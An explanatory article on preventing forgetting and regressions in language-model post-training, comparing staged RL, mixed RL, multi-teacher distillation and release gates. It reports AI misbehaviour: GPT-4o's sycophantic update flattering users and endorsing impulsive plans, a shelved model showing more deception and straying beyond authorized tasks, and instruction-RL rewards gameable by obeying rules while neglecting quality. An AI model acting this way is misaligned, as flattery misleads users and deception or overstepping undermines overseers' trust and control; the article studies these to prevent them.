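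The last two stages raised instruction following by 12 points and tool use by 22, but lowered mathematics by 2.4 points and programming by 2.7. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the drop in mathematics amounts to less than one problem. The losses may have stayed small because the second SFT stage included reasoning answers the model had written after RL, a form of self-generated replay.

The Qwen team suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialized skills, and it accepted the loss in exchange for versatility. Alibaba later went back to separate models for reasoning and for direct answers. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee et al., 2025) reports that the dedicated reasoning models did significantly better than the combined ones, though improvements in training may explain part of the difference.

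### One mixed stage

DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on reasoning, tool use and human preferences in a single RL stage instead of a sequence of stages, with the stated aim of avoiding catastrophic forgetting. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes first training specialist models in six areas, including mathematics, programming and search, and using them to write training data for the final model. The model trained on this data scored slightly below the specialists, and the RL stage closed the gap.

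As in pretraining, later batches can repair damage done by earlier ones. But this protects only the skills in the mixture, and DeepSeek did not publish scores showing how well it worked.

A mixed stage is also harder to run. Wang, Lee and colleagues point out that a simple rule can check a mathematics answer quickly, while checking a program means running it. In one of their setups, checking a batch of programs took 1,172 seconds, which they reduced to 416 by optimizing the process. The best training settings also differ between subjects. DeepSeek found that mathematics could do better with a weak KL penalty or none, while other areas benefited from a stronger one.

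### An ordered sequence

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade models instead train on one area at a time, from general to specialized. They start with SFT, then go through RLHF, followed by RL on following exact instructions, mathematics, programming contests and software repair. Each stage can have its own settings. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without reasoning.

| Test | SFT | RLHF | Instruction RL | Mathematics RL | Final model |
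|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 70.0 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 87.9 |
| IFEval | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 | 92.1 | 90.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 81.9 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 71.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 26.1 | 28.2 | 28.3 | 30.6 | 37.2 |

RLHF lowered the model's IFEval score by 20.7 points, and the next stage more than reversed the drop. Most other losses were small, which Wang, Lee and colleagues attribute partly to on-policy training and partly to rewards that are mostly consistent across areas, since a more accurate answer is better in almost all of them. They also kept the areas separate. When they left mathematics prompts in the RLHF data in an early experiment, the AIME 2025 score fell by 2%.

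Instruction RL had its own risk. A badly written summary still earns full marks for staying under 300 words, so the model can learn to satisfy the rule and neglect quality. For models that always reason, the researchers changed the reward to

reward = 1 + quality score between 0 and 1, if the answer obeys the instructions; otherwise 0

An answer that breaks the rules then gets no reward, however well written, and among answers that follow the rules, better ones get more reward. For the model in the table, they instead ran instruction RL only in non-reasoning mode.

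The right order of the RL stages depends on the model and the rewards. For the first Nemotron-Cascade, putting instruction RL before RLHF gave much worse results. For the second, a model with 30 billion weights, Yang, Liu and colleagues put instruction RL first. Their RLHF used a different reward model, which reasons about each answer before scoring it, and no longer noticeably harmed instruction following. The score on IFBench, another test of following exact instructions, was 83.1 after instruction RL and 82.9 in the final model.

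The second pipeline isn't a strict sequence either. One stage mixes science questions, tool use and structured output, because the researchers saw no loss from combining them. Mixing other areas into long-document training lowered unrelated scores, so that stage stayed separate. Even with careful ordering, scores drifted as the number of training tasks grew, so NVIDIA added a distillation stage to restore the balance.

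### Distilling specialists and earlier checkpoints

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation uses a different teacher for each kind of prompt. Lambert credits the technical report on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash with the first description of the modern form. A later paper from the same team, *MOPD* (2026), sets out three steps:

1. Train a base model on a broad set of examples with SFT.
2. Make several copies and train each with RL in one area.
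3. Return to the SFT model and train it on prompts from every area, each with the matching specialist as the teacher.

Each specialist is trained separately, so mathematics RL can't damage the programming specialist. Teams can train the specialists in parallel, and a failed run affects only one of them. The risk of interference moves to the last step, when one model has to learn from all the specialists at once.

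Several developers adopted this design in 2026. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes adding distillation to avoid relying only on consecutive RL stages, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had nine specialists, according to Lambert, who also notes that developers are far from unanimous about the method.

DeepSeek's V3.2 report recommended mixed RL as a way to avoid forgetting. About six months later, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) described replacing that stage entirely with distillation from more than ten specialist models, on the grounds that mixed RL and weight merging often reduce performance. DeepSeek did not publish a direct comparison, so the switch suggests that its engineers judged distillation to be better but doesn't show how large the benefit was.

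Earlier checkpoints can also serve as teachers. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a pipeline that runs RL for reasoning, then for agentic tasks, then for general use. The pipeline ends with a short distillation stage, in which the final checkpoints of earlier stages teach the model on prompts from their own training. This stage is meant to recover skills that were weakened along the way, but the report gives no scores from before and after it.

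NVIDIA published results from distilling three teachers into Nemotron-Cascade 2. The teachers were the original SFT model for mathematics, an RLHF checkpoint for user requests, and a checkpoint from the earlier RL stages for everything else. In 52 steps, distillation raised Arena-Hard scores from 71.5 to 85.5 on difficult prompts and from 40.6 to 71.0 on creative writing. RLHF took 160 steps to reach 80.7 and 71.2 on the same categories. This comparison doesn't count the training needed to produce the RLHF teacher. In a separate test that covered only mathematics, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0, matching the teacher.

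Distillation can cause regressions too. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that some scores peaked within a few steps and then declined. NVIDIA therefore split distillation into two stages. In the second, 10% of the prompts came from areas without a specialist, and the teacher for these was a frozen copy of the model from the end of the first stage. The copy limits drift on those prompts, much like the KL replay loss described earlier.

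### Comparing the designs

Developers' reports rarely compare designs on the same model, but *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Qiu, 2026) does so on a small scale, using a model with 1.5 billion weights and five specialists, in logic, mathematics, programming, safety and instruction following. The table shows how far each method's average score on 14 tests fell below that of learning from all five specialists at once.

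| Training | Models to keep | Shortfall in points |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist after another | None | 6.2 |
| With replay, same total in every stage | Previous version | 2.4 |
| With replay, seven steps per earlier area | Previous version | 0.4 |
| With a final recovery stage | Every checkpoint | 0.3 |
| With replay and a recovery stage | Every checkpoint | About 0 |

In the replay runs, the model trained on prompts from earlier areas with its own previous version as the teacher. Differences of less than about half a point are within the noise, so generous replay did as well as storing every checkpoint. However, the number of replay steps grows quickly with the number of stages. Five stages need 7 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 70 steps, and ten would need 315. Generous replay also led to a lower score on the newest area than the smaller replay budget did.

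Qiu also tried merging the specialists' weights with TIES, which needs no training. Merging all five at once produced a model that scored more than 3 points above every trained model. The conditions were unusually favorable, because each specialist's weights differed from the original model's by at most 0.5% of their overall size. Merging the specialists one at a time produced a model that gave safe answers to only 19.6% of a set of harmful requests, a failure that a good average score could easily hide.

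The method of transferring specialists' skills to a student model also affects how much the student forgets. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) compares SFT on specialists' answers with on-policy distillation, using a 1.7-billion-parameter student. With 8-billion-parameter teachers on a set of agent tasks, SFT recovered 99.3% of the specialists' ability and distillation recovered 73.3%, but SFT lowered scores on unrelated tests by 14.8 points, compared with 3.3 for distillation. A much larger teacher is not automatically the better choice, because with teachers the same size as the student, both methods recovered over 96% and forgetting differed much less (5.4 points for SFT and 2.1 for distillation).

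For a small team, the most practical step may be to save and test a checkpoint after every stage. The scores show which stage caused a loss, and the team can later use a checkpoint from before that stage as a teacher to restore the lost skill. Mixed RL is attractive when the tasks have similar answer lengths and checking times. Separate specialists make more sense when the tasks need different settings and the team has the resources for several runs.

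### Release gates

No pipeline prevents every regression, so the last protection is a release gate, a set of conditions that a new version has to meet before it replaces the live one. The gate is based on a regression suite, a set of tests whose prompts, settings and scoring stay the same from version to version. If another model grades the answers, that model has to stay the same too. Developers should add tests to the suite whenever users report a new kind of failure.

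The developer should set the thresholds before seeing any results, because a small drop is easy to excuse in a model that is otherwise better. Serious safety failures need a fixed limit that gains elsewhere can't offset. For other abilities, the developer can choose the largest acceptable drop.

A regression threshold can require evidence of a drop or evidence against one, and the choice affects which updates pass. Suppose a test has 4,000 questions and a tenth of the answers change, so the standard error of the net change is half a point. If the new version scores 0.3 points lower, a rule that blocks only statistically clear drops would pass it. A rule that requires evidence against a drop of more than one point would block it, because the true drop could plausibly be 1.3 points. The first rule also becomes easier to pass as the test shrinks, because the standard error grows. With 400 questions,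 the standard error is 1.6 points, and the rule would miss many drops of two or three points.

Evaluations should run the new version alongside the live one, with the same system prompt and tools, because stored scores may come from an older setup. They should also compare the new version with a fixed older one, to catch small losses that build up over several releases.

Some failures are too rare for a test suite to catch reliably. If one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a test with 1,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of including such a case. A service with 10 million conversations a day would expect about 10 cases a day if it sent 1% of them to the new version. A staged rollout can therefore catch failures that testing misses. It gives more users the new version only while complaints and the results of automatic checks stay within limits. Because this exposes real users to the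 failures, it can't replace testing for serious harms.

Rollback means returning to the previous version. The developer has to keep the old weights together with the matching prompts, tools and serving software, and should practice the switch before needing it.

### A missed regression and a blocked release

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 that made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the system prompt two days later to limit the harm and began a full rollback on April 28, which took about a day.

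In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained how it came to release a sycophantic model update. The update had passed its standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It suspected that the changes in the update, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

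The trial with users could hardly have caught this, because flattery tends to please people in the moment. The reward that had probably helped cause the problem had the same weakness. A gate needs some measures that training has not directly optimized, and a way for testers' doubts to stop a release. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat behavior problems of this kind as grounds for blocking a launch.

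In 2026, a gate stopped OpenAI from releasing a model. Reuters reported on September 28, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

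Neither case is known to involve forgetting. GPT-4o may have kept the ability to disagree with users but learned that flattery earned more reward. Public accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra don't show whether later training removed good behavior or no checkpoint ever had it. A release gate has to catch the problem either way, but finding the cause requires testing the intermediate checkpoints.

### Changed behavior and lost ability

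In 2023, many users believed that ChatGPT was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of generated programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a change in behavior is not the same as a loss of ability. Every number in the test was prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "not prime". GPT-4 had mostly switched its default answer from "prime" to "not prime". The June version had also started to put formatting marks around its programs. The coding test tried to run these marks as code and never checked whether the programs were correct.

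Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added non-prime numbers. Accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, so the change in default answer didn't fully explain the drop. They traced part of it to the June version responding less to requests to reason step by step. This too could be a change in behavior, and the experiment doesn't show whether a different prompt would have restored the old accuracy.

The formatting marks were still a regression for anyone whose software ran GPT-4's generated code directly. A provider can reduce this harm by keeping dated versions available, so customers have time to run their own tests before they switch.
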